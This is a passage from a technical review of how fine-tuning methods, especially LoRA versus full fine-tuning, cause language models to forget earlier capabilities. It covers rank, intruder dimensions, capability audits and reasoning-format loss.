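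This does not overturn the result on code. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* trained Llama-2 models on the same mathematical word problems that Biderman and colleagues used, and both papers found that full fine-tuning had the better trade-off on them. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* lists LoRA learning rates only for its mathematics runs. The 18.5-point advantage on code came from models trained at one learning rate for each method, and a lower rate might have reduced the damage from full fine-tuning. Testing this would require repeating the code experiment at several learning rates. The optimizers also differed. Biderman and colleagues used LionW, while full fine-tuning in *Optimizer-Model Consistency* did best with AdamW, the optimizer used to pretrain Llama-2.

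In other comparisons, the two methods learned and forgot about equally. *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) added knowledge to Qwen2.5-1.5B from four question sets on general subjects, medicine, science and common sense. LoRA learned the same number of new answers as full fine-tuning on three sets and two more on the fourth. Across the four sets, LoRA forgot 705 answers and full fine-tuning forgot 703. The adapters had rank 16 and covered only the attention layers, so neither the low rank nor the limited coverage reduced forgetting here.

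Similarly, LoRA and full fine-tuning caused comparable forgetting in the translation experiments of *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation* (2025). The paper suggests that translation required only a small change to the models because they could already translate well, whereas code required a larger one. Biderman and colleagues had given a similar explanation for the small difference between the two methods on mathematics. Both explanations were proposed after the results were known. A direct test would vary how much the new data differs from the old while holding the amount of learning fixed.

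LoRA and full fine-tuning can change a model in different ways even when the resulting scores are equal. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) found that the two methods produced weight matrices with very different structures.

The learning rate also matters when LoRA is compared only with other adapter methods. *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (2026) tested six adapter methods, including LoRA, and chose each learning rate by the score on the new task. LoRA had the lowest average forgetting in 9 of 12 settings. In one of the other three, with small adapters on a Qwen model, this procedure gave LoRA an unusually high learning rate, and LoRA had the most forgetting of the six methods.

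### Scaling laws and the effect of rank

*Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (Kalajdzievski, 2024), which appeared before the experiments on code and mathematics, argued that changing the LoRA rank would not prevent forgetting. Kalajdzievski trained Llama-2-7B-chat for 260 steps on either general instructions or 100 recent news articles, with ranks from 8 to 256, and measured forgetting as the fine-tuned model's loss on the original model's next-token predictions for Wikipedia text.

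Forgetting rose in a nearly straight line as the fine-tuning loss fell:

forgetting ≈ s − c × fine-tuning loss.

The slope c was 1.73 for the instructions and 1.06 for the news. On the instructions, then, each fall of 0.1 in fine-tuning loss came with a rise of about 0.17 in forgetting. The line explained 94.5% of the variation in forgetting for the instructions and 97.4% for the news. Fine-tuning loss itself followed a power law in the number of trained weights, P, and the number of steps, N:

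fine-tuning loss ≈ k[(a/P)^p + (b/N)^q]^u + m,

where the other letters are constants fitted to the data. A higher rank or a longer run lowered the loss on the new text and raised forgetting along roughly the same line. Kalajdzievski concluded that neither early stopping nor a different rank could avoid forgetting at a given level of learning.

That conclusion is about LoRA models of different ranks, since the main experiments did not include full fine-tuning. The measure also counts any change from the original model's predictions as forgetting, even when the new prediction is better. In one run, accuracy on ARC-Challenge fell only from 54.1% to 52.0%, but the fine-tuned model answered about a third of the questions differently from the original. A later paper, *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (2025), fitted scaling laws for full fine-tuning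 and left LoRA for future work.

Narula, Sharma and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of rank again in *Capacity-Gated Forgetting in LoRA Fine-Tuning*, using a newer model, Qwen3.5-9B-Base. They trained it on United States medical licensing exam questions, which cover a domain rather than a behavior, and scored each MMLU subject separately. Across 11 experiments, rank had the strongest effect on forgetting, and this effect is very unlikely to be due to chance (χ² = 166.5, p < 10⁻³⁵). But the test doesn't separate the effect of rank from that of the update's size.

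They explain the pattern with a capacity ratio, ρ = r/d. They report that forgetting is uniform across subjects below a threshold near ρ = 1, and that above it forgetting depends on how close a subject is to medicine. If d is the width of the weight matrix, as in most descriptions of LoRA, then rank 16 in a matrix of width 4096 gives a ratio of about 0.004. Ordinary adapters would then be far below the threshold and would be expected to cause losses in subjects unrelated to medicine too.

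By contrast, *Investigating and Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Medical Knowledge Injection* reports that models are more likely to forget knowledge close to the new material and barely forget unrelated knowledge. MMLU's subject scores alone make it hard to tell which kind of knowledge declines more, because some subjects have only about 100 questions, which gives their scores a standard error of around four points.

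Narula and colleagues' results also conflict with the idea that a given amount of learning brings a fixed amount of forgetting. Their forgetting score was 0.352 without replay, 0.142 when they added 100 real examples to the training data, and 0.070 when they instead added 100 examples generated by the model. In a check at rank 16 and 500 steps, accuracy on the medical questions was 78.0% without replay, 77.5% with real examples and 78.5% with generated ones. The generated examples thus reduced forgetting by 80% with no loss of target accuracy, which means that Kalajdzievski's line describes ordinary fine-tuning data and is not a limit on what LoRA can achieve.

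### From domains to behaviors

Training two copies of a model on the same data, one with LoRA and one with full fine-tuning, isolates the effect of the method better than comparing models from different laboratories, as long as each method has a suitable learning rate. But these experiments mostly taught code, mathematics, medicine or customer tasks. The general instruction data came closer to behavioral training, but it covered many skills rather than a single persona, tone or refusal pattern. None of these experiments measured how much a model forgets under each method when both have produced a narrow behavior of the same strength.

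If LoRA's advantage is largest when the new data differ most from the old, as the explanations for the domain results suggest, it should be small for a persona that answers familiar questions in ordinary English. But a persona can change the wording of almost every answer even though the subject matter stays the same, and nobody has established which kind of difference matters.

Capacity is another reason to expect a small difference. Thinking Machines cites earlier work in which networks stored about two bits of information per weight, and estimates that memorizing training text takes at most about one bit per token. At that rate, 5,000 persona responses of 300 tokens each contain at most about 1.5 million bits. A rank-1 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B has about three million weights, enough to store roughly six million bits. This comparison is rough because the storage figure comes from synthetic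 data and very long training, but it suggests that even the smallest adapter could learn such a persona fully. The safety-training experiments in which rank 1 was enough are consistent with that.

If LoRA learns the persona fully, it can forget less than full fine-tuning only if its update is smaller or overlaps less with the inputs other skills depend on. There is some evidence that LoRA makes a more limited update in general instruction training. In a study by Ghosh and colleagues, described by He and colleagues, LoRA changed the models' token probabilities less than full fine-tuning did, and concentrated the changes in places such as the beginnings of sentences. A warm tone or a refusal may depend heavily on how a response begins, so LoRA might be able to teach one with little change to the rest of the answer. But full fine-tuning fitted the training data more closely, so the LoRA models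 may have stayed closer to the original because they had learned the instructions less well.

The three multiple-choice tests that Biderman and colleagues used would not detect a loss like that in Kuaishou's role-playing model, which became much worse at calling software tools. A model fine-tuned with LoRA could therefore keep its scores on common-sense questions while losing the ability to write code, speak another language or follow a detailed instruction.

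## Inspecting the weights: intruder dimensions and the rank of updates

Two fine-tuned models can score the same on a benchmark and still have very different weights. Researchers study these differences by comparing each weight matrix before and after fine-tuning, which requires no prompts or test questions. The comparison shows how large an update is, how many directions it uses and which layers changed most. It does not show which skills declined, because that also depends on the inputs each layer receives.

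### The singular value decomposition

The main tool is the singular value decomposition (SVD), which rewrites any matrix as a sum of simple parts:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each part responds to one input direction, vᵢ, and produces one output direction, uᵢ. The singular value σᵢ sets the strength of that part, and the parts are ordered from strongest to weakest. The input directions are at right angles to one another, and so are the output directions. The list of singular values is the matrix's spectrum, and the number of nonzero values is its rank.

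Most updates from full fine-tuning have full rank in this strict sense, so researchers usually count only the strongest directions. A common method is to square the singular values and count how many of the largest are needed to reach 90% of the total, often called the energy. If the singular values are 10, 5 and 1, their squares are 100, 25 and 1. The strongest direction holds 79% of the energy and the top two hold 99%, so the count is two.

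### The rank of full fine-tuning updates

LoRA's inventors had hypothesized that adapting a model requires changing its weights in only a few directions. Biderman and colleagues checked this in Llama-2-7B models they had fully fine-tuned on raw Python code, a domain rather than a behavior. At the earliest checkpoint, after 0.25 billion tokens, the rank of the updates by the 90% measure was 10 to 100 times the usual LoRA rank, and it grew with further training. The rank was higher in the feed-forward layers than in the attention layers.

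The spectrum of the weights themselves barely changed. In one attention matrix with 4096 directions, about 2,000 were needed to reach 90% both before and after training. Adding weak random noise to a weight matrix gave a similar spectrum. Biderman and colleagues point out that a low-rank solution might exist even though full fine-tuning did not find it, and that SFT might produce lower-rank updates than continued pretraining.

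A very narrow change can have a lower rank. *Behemoth* (2026) used full fine-tuning to make a single edit to a small model trained on synthetic data, and fewer than 40 of 256 directions captured 95% of the update. But updates of quite different ranks gave similar results, and the paper concludes that the number of directions needed to capture most of an update is a poor guide to choosing a LoRA rank.

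Whether an update counts as high-rank also depends on the measure. Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, fully fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B on 10,000 instruction examples and compared the updates with random matrices. The share of directions needed to reach 90% of the energy differed modestly, at 54% for the updates and 72% for the random matrices. The share of energy in the strongest direction differed much more, at 4.2% for the updates and 0.6% for the random matrices. The updates therefore had a few strong directions and a long tail of weak ones.

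A model can lose skills even when its spectrum barely changes. Altaf added random updates to Qwen3-0.6B-Base, each the same size as the real update that had turned it into a chat model. The effective rank of the weights, another measure of how many directions they use, changed by only 0.5%, but accuracy on GSM8K fell from 59.5% to between 4% and 6%. Full fine-tuning on code also left the Llama-2 spectrum almost intact but reduced general capabilities more than LoRA did.

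The spectrum of an update is also weak evidence of what behavior a model has learned. Altaf trained one model with DPO on 10,000 preference pairs and another on the same pairs with the better and worse responses swapped in a random half, which left no overall preference to learn. On new pairs, the first model favored the better response 65% of the time and the second 51%. Yet the spectra of the two updates had nearly the same shape, and the updates' strongest directions overlapped about as much as those of two ordinary DPO runs.

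### What an intruder dimension is

Shuttleworth and colleagues compared the directions themselves instead of counting them. Let x₁, x₂, … be the singular vectors of the original matrix, and let y be a singular vector of the fine-tuned one. Then y is an intruder dimension if

maxᵢ |cos(y, xᵢ)| < ε.

A cosine of 1 means that two vectors point the same way, and 0 means that they are at right angles. The sign is ignored because singular vectors can be flipped freely. The threshold ε is a choice, often 0.5. Detection takes five steps:

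1. Compute the SVD of the original matrix and of the fine-tuned matrix.
2. Take the k strongest output directions of the fine-tuned matrix, usually ten.
3. Compute the cosine between each of these and every output direction of the original matrix.
4. Count a direction as an intruder if its largest cosine is below ε.
5. Repeat for every weight matrix in the model and add up the counts.

A new direction can resemble none of the original directions, even though they span the whole space, because it can be a blend of many of them. In 4096 dimensions, an equal blend of all the original directions has a cosine of only 1/√4096, or about 0.016, with each of them.

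Shuttleworth and colleagues found intruder dimensions in LoRA versions of Llama-2-7B trained on code or mathematics, at ranks up to 256, and in versions of LLaMA-7B trained to follow instructions. RoBERTa-base, a small older model, also had them at ranks up to 16. So did models trained with four LoRA variants: AdaLoRA, which distributes rank among matrices; LoRA+, which gives A and B different learning rates; PiSSA, which starts from the original matrix's strongest directions; and VeRA, which trains only scaling factors around fixed random matrices.

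Full fine-tuning almost never produced an intruder dimension among the ten strongest directions, and neither did a LoRA adapter of rank 2048 trained on mathematics. Training on code was a partial exception. When the search covered the whole matrix, LoRA and full fine-tuning had similar numbers of intruders.

An intruder can arise when a random direction is added to a matrix with a strength greater than σ₁, the matrix's largest singular value, because the added direction then becomes the strongest one. LoRA has to fit its whole change into a few directions, so each of them can become strong. Xie and Alanwar found that full fine-tuning spread its updates to Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B over roughly 350 to 400 directions. The strongest new direction typically had less than 1% of the strength needed to create an intruder.

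They also built artificial updates of equal size. An update concentrated in one random direction created an intruder dimension in every matrix tested, while an update spread over 16 random directions had to be three times as strong to do the same. Updates aligned with the original matrix's strongest directions created none at any strength.

### Intruders and forgetting

Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa on six text-classification tasks and measured forgetting as loss on text like its pretraining data. LoRA forgot less than full fine-tuning on all six. The two methods' task accuracy was within about a point on four tasks, but on the two common-sense tasks some LoRA models scored more than three points lower. The researchers nonetheless describe the accuracy as equal, in support of the claim that LoRA forgets less even when it learns as much.

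LoRA's advantage disappeared at high learning rates. In a series of rank-8 runs on one task, the models trained at the highest rates had many intruder dimensions and forgot more than the fully fine-tuned model, though their task accuracy was similar.

The scaling factor α also mattered. With α fixed at 8, adapters of every rank had intruder dimensions, and high-rank adapters forgot much more than with α = 2r, although task accuracy was about the same. Their updates also used few of the available directions. At rank 768, the effective rank of the update stayed below 50, compared with more than 100 when α was 2r. These differences may not be due to α alone, because the α = 2r runs used lower learning rates at higher ranks.

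Across learning rates and training lengths, the number of intruder dimensions in RoBERTa had a rank correlation of 0.971 with forgetting. Across training epochs in Llama-2-7B, the correlation was 0.59. Neither model showed a significant correlation between the number of intruders and task accuracy. But higher learning rates and longer training also make the whole update larger, so the correlations alone cannot show that intruders cause forgetting.

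To test for causation, Shuttleworth and colleagues shrank the strongest intruder in each matrix after training:

W = W₀ + ΔW + (λ − 1)σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ.

Here, i is the intruder's position in the fine-tuned matrix's SVD. Setting λ to 1 leaves the matrix unchanged, and setting it to 0 removes the intruder. In a rank-256 Llama-2-7B model trained on mathematics, λ = 0.3 removed 33.3% of the forgetting and lowered accuracy by 0.1%. The table gives the results for all six Llama-2-7B models, as percentage changes from the unedited fine-tuned model.

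| Training data | Rank | Accuracy, λ = 0.3 | Forgetting, λ = 0.3 | Accuracy, λ = 0.7 | Forgetting, λ = 0.7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics | 16 | −15.0 | −46.5 | −2.7 | −28.2 |
| Mathematics | 64 | −5.8 | −29.1 | +0.3 | −14.2 |
| Mathematics | 256 | −0.1 | −33.3 | +0.5 | −15.5 |
| Code | 16 | −1.6 | −37.5 | −0.1 | −13.2 |
| Code | 64 | −5.0 | −12.7 | +0.3 | −4.3 |
| Code | 256 | −4.3 | −12.8 | −0.9 | −7.0 |

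The 33.3% result is the most favorable trade-off in the table. The same edit made the rank-16 mathematics model lose 15% of its accuracy. Milder shrinking, with λ = 0.7, reduced forgetting in every model and never lowered accuracy by more than 2.7%.

As a control, they shrank a neighboring direction from pretraining with a similar singular value in the RoBERTa models. This increased forgetting and reduced task accuracy more sharply than shrinking the intruder did. The models were therefore not insensitive to losing a strong direction.

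Shrinking the rest of the update by the same amount might reduce forgetting just as much as shrinking an intruder does, and the experiment did not test this. The control shrank an original direction, which removes something the model had before fine-tuning, whereas shrinking an intruder undoes part of the fine-tuning.

### Replications and challenges

Xie and Alanwar found intruders in newer models and derived the strength at which they should first appear in a layer:

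s* = θ / (γσ₁(BA)).

Here γ is α/r, σ₁(BA) is the largest singular value of the adapter's product, and θ is computed from the spectrum of the original matrix alone. If s* is below 1, the adapter should already have created an intruder at its normal strength. The predicted threshold was within a factor of two of the measured one in 82% of layers, but giving every layer its adapter's median measured threshold did about as well. The formula was more useful for predicting which layers would have intruders. Adapters with lower thresholds also began to raise perplexity on Wikipedia text at lower strengths (a rank correlation of 0.86 across 16 adapters).

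The share of layers with intruder dimensions varied widely between base models. After the same rank-256 training on mathematics, it was 0% in OLMo-2-7B, 8% to 17% in the Qwen and Llama models, and 91% in Mistral-7B. After training on chat data, which is closer to behavioral training, it was 4% in Qwen, 5% in Llama and 68% in Mistral. The same settings might therefore produce a harmless persona adapter in one model and a damaging one in another.

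Shuttleworth and colleagues found fewer intruder dimensions at high ranks, but in Xie and Alanwar's Mistral models the share of layers with intruders rose from 49% at rank 8 to 91% at rank 256. The learning rate may explain the difference, since Shuttleworth and colleagues lowered it as rank increased in their RoBERTa runs.

Xie and Alanwar amplified either the layers predicted to have intruder dimensions or the other layers, by the same total amount. In Mistral, they reported that amplifying the predicted layers caused 240 times as much forgetting as amplifying the others. In Qwen and Llama, it caused only about 1.5 times as much.

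Making the update smaller worked well. Halving the learning rate for Mistral cut the rise in perplexity from 4.71 to 1.12 and the share of layers with intruders from 91% to 27%, with no loss of accuracy on mathematics. Reducing α by the same factor in every layer worked about as well as using the formula to set it separately for each layer. Developers may therefore find intruders more useful as a warning that an update is too strong than as something to repair.

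*VeFA* (2025) objects to the definition of intruder dimensions because cosine similarity depends on the order of a network's internal units, which can be rearranged without changing what the network computes. It proposes a definition based on the subspaces that the singular vectors span. The objection probably matters less within a single fine-tuning run, which starts from the original weights and should not reorder the units.

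Studies of training objectives also disagree about how far the original directions move. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers barely rotates a model's strongest directions, while SFT distorts them more. *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (2025) found that both methods rotate the strongest directions by the same amount, about 25 to 30 degrees. A direction rotated by 30 degrees still has a cosine similarity of 0.87 with the original, so it would not count as an intruder at the usual threshold.

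### Training on several tasks in sequence

LoRA's advantage reversed when Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa on six tasks in sequence, merging the adapter into the weights after each task and starting a new one. Performance on earlier tasks fell faster with LoRA at every rank than with full fine-tuning, and it fell fastest at the lowest ranks. With LoRA, each task added its own intruder dimensions, while full fine-tuning largely preserved the original directions. The researchers retrained the small output layer for each task before testing it, so the losses reflect damage to the model's internal representations and not just an outdated output layer.

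Other experiments found instead that models forget less with LoRA than with full fine-tuning. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* repeated its BERT comparison on RoBERTa-base, the model Shuttleworth and colleagues used. Accuracy on earlier tasks fell by 1.7 points with LoRA and 24.2 points with full fine-tuning. In *GeRe* (2025), a language model trained on 15 tasks in sequence also forgot less with LoRA.

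Differences in training settings probably explain much of the conflict. These two studies adapted only two attention matrices in each layer, whereas Shuttleworth and colleagues adapted every large matrix. Shuttleworth and colleagues also trained rank-8 LoRA at more than seven times the learning rate used in the BERT and RoBERTa comparison, where LoRA may have caused less forgetting because the model learned less.

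Theory suggests that the starting model also matters. In the two-layer network that Marchetta and colleagues analyzed, LoRA protected the first task only if the hidden units had not yet specialized in it. Once the units had specialized, LoRA reused them, and the network forgot as much as it did under full fine-tuning.

A developer who merges an adapter for a warm tone and then trains another for refusals is also training in sequence, although none of these experiments trained models on behaviors. Shuttleworth and colleagues recommend keeping adapters separate, which prevents intruder dimensions from accumulating in the shared weights.

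## Broad capability audits: which skills decline after fine-tuning

Developers must test many skills to find out which ones a model has lost, because one score can hold steady while another falls sharply. In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model with 80 billion weights on legal data. Its scores rose by 0.4% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and by 0.7% on IFEval, but its performance in languages other than English fell by 16.4%.

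### How CapTrack measures decline

CapTrack, from Thomson Reuters and university partners, combines 28 existing benchmarks, some modified, and sorts 52 measures into three groups. The first covers what a model can do when prompted well, including knowledge, mathematics, code, reasoning and work in other languages. The second covers what the model does by default, such as whether it attempts a request and how complete and long its answers are. The third covers how reliably it carries out instructions, which includes producing valid structured output, calling tools, citing sources and remembering earlier turns of a conversation.

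CapTrack reports each result as a change relative to the same model's score before training, so a fall from 70 to 56 is a 20% loss. This measure makes models with high starting scores look more stable, as Thede and colleagues acknowledge. A five-point drop is a 5.6% loss from a starting score of 90 but a 16.7% loss from 30.

GPT-4o-mini graded 14 of the 52 measures. Relative changes varied by only about one percentage point when other models did the grading, so the choice of grader cannot explain the larger losses.

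The researchers fine-tuned seven chat models from the Qwen 3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, ranging from 4 to 80 billion parameters. The main experiments used full fine-tuning, with SFT, DPO or SFT followed by DPO, for one pass over legal or medical data. Each SFT set had 60,000 examples, half of them general, and each preference set had about 126,000 pairs, 60% of them general. This was domain training, but the preference data also rewarded a style of answering. The medical pairs, for instance, took account of empathy and tone.

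### Supervised fine-tuning and preference optimization

Average performance fell by 12.66% after SFT but only about 2.5% after DPO. The gap remained when Thede and colleagues matched the two methods on number of examples, mix of domains, learning rate and batch size.

On the legal data, DPO forgot less than SFT even though it learned more. Averaged over the seven models, scores on LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tasks, rose by 4.3% after DPO and 2.3% after SFT. On the medical data, which method learned more depends on the test. SFT made all seven models better at classifying causal claims in biomedical text, while DPO made two of them worse. But when a grading model compared medical advice from each trained model with advice from the original model, it preferred the DPO model's advice 69% to 89% of the time and the SFT model's 9% to 42% of the time.

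Thede and colleagues attribute DPO's smaller losses to its frozen reference copy, which discourages the model from moving far from where it started. SFT has no reference copy. It also trains the model to reproduce whole responses, including their length and layout, which probably explains why many of the largest changes were in the model's habits. The table lists average losses after SFT on the legal data, ordered roughly from the most to the least vulnerable skills.

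| Skill or habit | Loss in a strongly affected family | Loss in a less affected family |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attempting a task with missing information | Gemma, 54.9% | Llama, 17.5% |
| Using lists, tables and other formatting | Gemma, 46.5% | Qwen, 6.9% |
| Length of answers | Gemma, 39.3% | Qwen, 3.4% |
| Other languages | Llama, 29.4% | Gemma, little change |
| Completeness of answers | Gemma, 18.5% | Qwen, 0.9% |
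| Consistency over several turns | Llama, 16.6% | Gemma, 10.2% |
| Following instructions | Llama, 13.5% | Qwen, 2.1% |
| Knowledge, mathematics and code | Gemma, 11.3% | Llama, 4.3% |
| Valid structured output | Llama, 9.2% | Qwen and Gemma, under 5% |
| Reasoning | Llama, 8.2% | Qwen, little change |
| Calling tools | Llama, 7.2% | Gemma, little change |
| Understanding supplied text | Under 5% in all families | Under 5% in all families |

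The top of the table mixes lost skills with changes that a developer might want. To test how models handle missing information, the researchers cut the last 100 tokens from long prompts, which removed the question. The score fell when a model refused to answer. Refusing may be reasonable when there is no question, and a legal publisher may prefer a cautious model. It may also prefer shorter answers with fewer bullet points.

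The loss in other languages is harder to justify, because specializing a model in law does not require making it worse at the tasks CapTrack uses to measure this skill: mathematics problems in ten languages and reading questions in six. If the training examples were mostly in English, as instruction data usually are, the result resembles the loss of French that Luo and colleagues saw after English-only fine-tuning. DPO also hurt multilingual performance more than most other skills, with losses of about 9%.

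In the multi-turn test, a grading model checked whether a second answer respected what the user had said earlier. Across the trained models, this score tended to fall as answers became shorter and less formatted, so some of the decline may come from terse replies that left out content the grading model gave credit for.

Most of the losses in the knowledge, mathematics and code category were in mathematics and code. Tool use declined mainly on tasks that needed several steps. Performance on single-turn requests in the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard stayed fairly stable, whereas Kuaishou's role-playing model did much worse on that benchmark after training. Models still cited sources in the right format but cited the wrong ones more often, and small models had the largest losses in citation. On most other measures, model size did not predict forgetting.

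Applying DPO after SFT restored some scores. In Llama models, the loss in instruction-following shrank from 13.5% to 1.7%, and answers became more complete than before either step. But Llama models trained with DPO alone scored 7.1% lower on refusing unsafe requests.

Three models with 8 to 14 billion weights lost about 4% on average when fine-tuned with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. That is close to the average loss with DPO, but the Llama model became noticeably worse at following instructions and producing valid structured output.

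### General data, LoRA and model merging

Training on more general data did not consistently reduce forgetting. To test whether the narrowness of legal text explained these losses, Thede and colleagues retrained their mid-sized models, replacing the legal data with the same amount from Tülu 3, a public collection of general instructions and preferences. Mathematics and reasoning declined slightly more than with the legal data, while structured output and performance on reworded questions held up better.

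Removing the general half of the legal training mix made some skills decline more and others less. The losses in the table above occurred even though half of the SFT examples were general, which is a large share for replay.

This seems to conflict with Narula and colleagues' finding that adding 100 examples sharply reduced forgetting, but they trained a base model and measured only MMLU subjects. The models in CapTrack had already been chat-trained on undisclosed data, and a public instruction set may not be similar enough to that data to preserve what the models learned from it.

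LoRA did not remove the trade-off either. At a fixed learning rate, higher ranks improved legal performance and increased forgetting. Raising the learning rate had the same two effects in Llama-3.1-8B at ranks 8, 16 and 32. The highest learning rate tried was 10 times the one used for full fine-tuning, the ratio Thinking Machines recommends. Runs at lower rates were probably undertrained and would forget less for that reason alone.

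Model merging combines the weights of the fine-tuned model with those of the original. The main tests used TIES, which keeps only the largest weight changes before combining the models. As the fine-tuned model's share increased, legal performance improved and general capabilities declined. Five other merging set-ups gave the same pattern in Llama-3.1-8B. The most promising variant merged the SFT model with the original and then applied DPO, which recovered some legal performance while keeping part of the protection against general capability loss.

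These tests show that no method let a model learn more without forgetting more, but they do not show that the methods are equally good. One method could still retain more capability than the others at every level of learning. The comparisons also used average forgetting, so a method that protected an important skill could look no better than one that protected an unimportant skill.

### Changes in released models

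Thede and colleagues controlled the training themselves. Harmon and colleagues (ICLR 2026) instead compared nearly 30 released models with the checkpoints their developers had started from, using 12 public benchmarks with close to 100 subdivisions. Their results show what happens in training pipelines used in practice, but the developers chose different data, methods and amounts of training, so a difference between two models cannot be traced to any one choice.

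The comparison uses the item-level method and the correction for guessing explained earlier. Forgetting counts as low when fewer than 10% of items went from right to wrong, moderate from 10% to 20%, and high above 20%. When Harmon and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-7B with its coding version, average scores suggested little forgetting, but the item-level count showed a moderate amount.

Some of those flips may not come from training. The models sampled their answers with some randomness, so the same model can answer a question correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. If a model has an 80% chance of answering each four-option question correctly, then on average 16% of its answers (0.8 × 0.2) will go from right to wrong between two independent runs. The correction for guessing removes only 1.3 points. The remaining 14.7% would count as "moderate" forgetting, even though the model never changed.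 Real models answer some questions much more reliably than others, which lowers this figure. Running the original model twice would give an estimate of the actual rate.

With that caution, most of the forgetting was low or moderate:

- Models trained further on code or mathematics lost a little across most subjects, and the mathematics models lost more.
- Instruction tuning of base models caused low to moderate forgetting, mostly in general knowledge and culture, while mathematics improved.
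- Training base models on worked reasoning brought larger gains in mathematics and logic, with similar forgetting.
- Chat models trained on small reasoning datasets barely changed.

The reported loss of cultural knowledge is based on a "culture" category with only two tasks, one about judging whether statements about sports are plausible and one about recommending films. Two tasks are too few to establish that fine-tuning erodes cultural knowledge in general.

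The gains in mathematics can also be consistent with CapTrack, where mathematics was among the weaker points of Llama and Gemma. Base models often fail to answer questions in the expected way, which instruction tuning can fix. A released chat model has already been instruction-tuned, so it has less to gain from further training and more to lose.

The two studies disagree about model size and merging. Harmon and colleagues generally found less forgetting in larger models, while Thede and colleagues found no consistent trend. Larger models may assign higher probability to their answers, which would reduce random flips in an item-level count. Merging worked less well in the released models. When Harmon and colleagues merged OpenThinker3-7B, a reasoning model, with the chat model it was trained from, the result often repeated words without ever giving an answer. They suggest that the two models'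 weights had moved too far apart. The weights in Thede and colleagues' models had probably moved less, since those models were trained for one pass at a low learning rate.

Answer format accounts for some of the worst results in the released models. Models trained on code reasoning showed high forgetting, but when Harmon and colleagues read the responses, they found that some gave a number where the test required a letter, or put the answer inside Python code. Coding models that seemed to forget a great deal under a chat prompt forgot much less when the prompt included worked examples.

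### Losing the format needed to answer

Reasoning models also depend on format, because they write out their working between special markers, as a reasoning trace, before giving a final answer. Ordinary fine-tuning data contain only the final answer, so training can teach the model to skip or mishandle the trace. Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026) tested this in *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* by fine-tuning four reasoning models on one domain, chemistry, using LoRA at rank 16. The data were 2,674 questions with explained answers but no traces.

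They represented the missing trace either with an empty reasoning block or with no block at all. They also tried masking, which keeps the empty block in the example but does not train the model to produce it. Finally, they had a stronger model write traces for the training data. The table gives results for Qwen3-8B, in percent, on 256 questions from each test. A valid trace is complete and not empty.

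| Training data | Chemistry: correct | Chemistry: valid traces | GSM8K: correct | GSM8K: valid traces |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before fine-tuning | 28.9 | 73.0 | 95.3 | 98.4 |
| Empty block | 54.1 | 0.0 | 79.5 | 60.2 |
| No block | 52.3 | 0.0 | 96.3 | 96.3 |
| Empty block, masked | 42.8 | 81.4 | 96.5 | 99.8 |
| Traces from a stronger model | 50.8 | 99.2 | 96.7 | 99.6 |

The model lost almost 16 points on arithmetic when its chemistry training data included an empty thinking block. When it was trained on the same questions and answers without the block, it learned nearly as much chemistry and lost nothing on arithmetic, so the formatting caused the difference. Many developers would leave this formatting at its default, which for Qwen3-8B is to include the empty block.

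Nearly all the loss in arithmetic accuracy came from responses that began a trace but stopped, or ran on, before reaching an answer. These made up 18% of all responses and counted as wrong because they contained no final answer. Among the responses that still had a valid trace, 98.4% were correct. About 22% of all responses had an empty trace, and the reported figures imply that about 93% of these were correct, so skipping the working did little harm to arithmetic at this level.

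Olmo-3-7B shows the same problem in a more extreme form. Its arithmetic accuracy fell from 96.5% to 41.4% when the training data had no reasoning block. Yet 92.2% of its responses with a complete trace were correct, and almost all the others broke off partway through. Adding traces from the stronger model protected Qwen3-8B completely but was the most harmful option for Olmo, cutting its accuracy to 21.1%.

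Changes in format explain only part of the decline. In a Llama model trained on DeepSeek's reasoning data, arithmetic accuracy fell from 89.2% to 76.0% even among responses with valid traces. Nemotron-7B lost its traces on chemistry but stayed within about two points of its original arithmetic score. Masking helped most of the models, though it also reduced how much chemistry Qwen3-8B learned.

Shemla, Yakobe and colleagues (2026), in *Internalizing Tool Knowledge in Small Language Models via QLoRA Fine-Tuning*, report a larger loss that may also involve format. They taught two small models to plan industrial maintenance tasks with a fixed set of 23 tools, without listing the tools in the prompt. They used QLoRA, which trains a LoRA adapter on a model whose frozen weights are stored at lower precision. They trained on about 1,700 examples, most of them structured plans. Both models then planned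 better than a Gemma model without this training that was given the full list of tools.

Accuracy on general question answering fell after fine-tuning. On 100 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, Qwen3-4B fell from 75% to 46%, while Gemma 4 E4B fell from 84% to 67% at rank 32 and to 69% at rank 8. At rank 32, Gemma missed 21 questions it had previously answered correctly and correctly answered only four it had previously missed. The overall declines are too large to be sampling error, but the two-point difference between ranks could be. The results for individual subjects are also unreliable. For example, Qwen's reported fall from 75% to 25% in logic appears to be a change from six correct answers to two, out of eight questions.

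Shemla and colleagues asked each model to reason step by step and stopped it after 512 tokens. A model that had learned to write long structured plans could run out of tokens or never commit to a letter, and the grader would mark it wrong. The researchers did not test whether this explains the 29-point drop, which they could do by raising the token limit or by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to the four options. Until then, the drop shows that the tuned model performs worse when asked in this way, but not how much knowledge it lost.

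### From domain training to behavioral training

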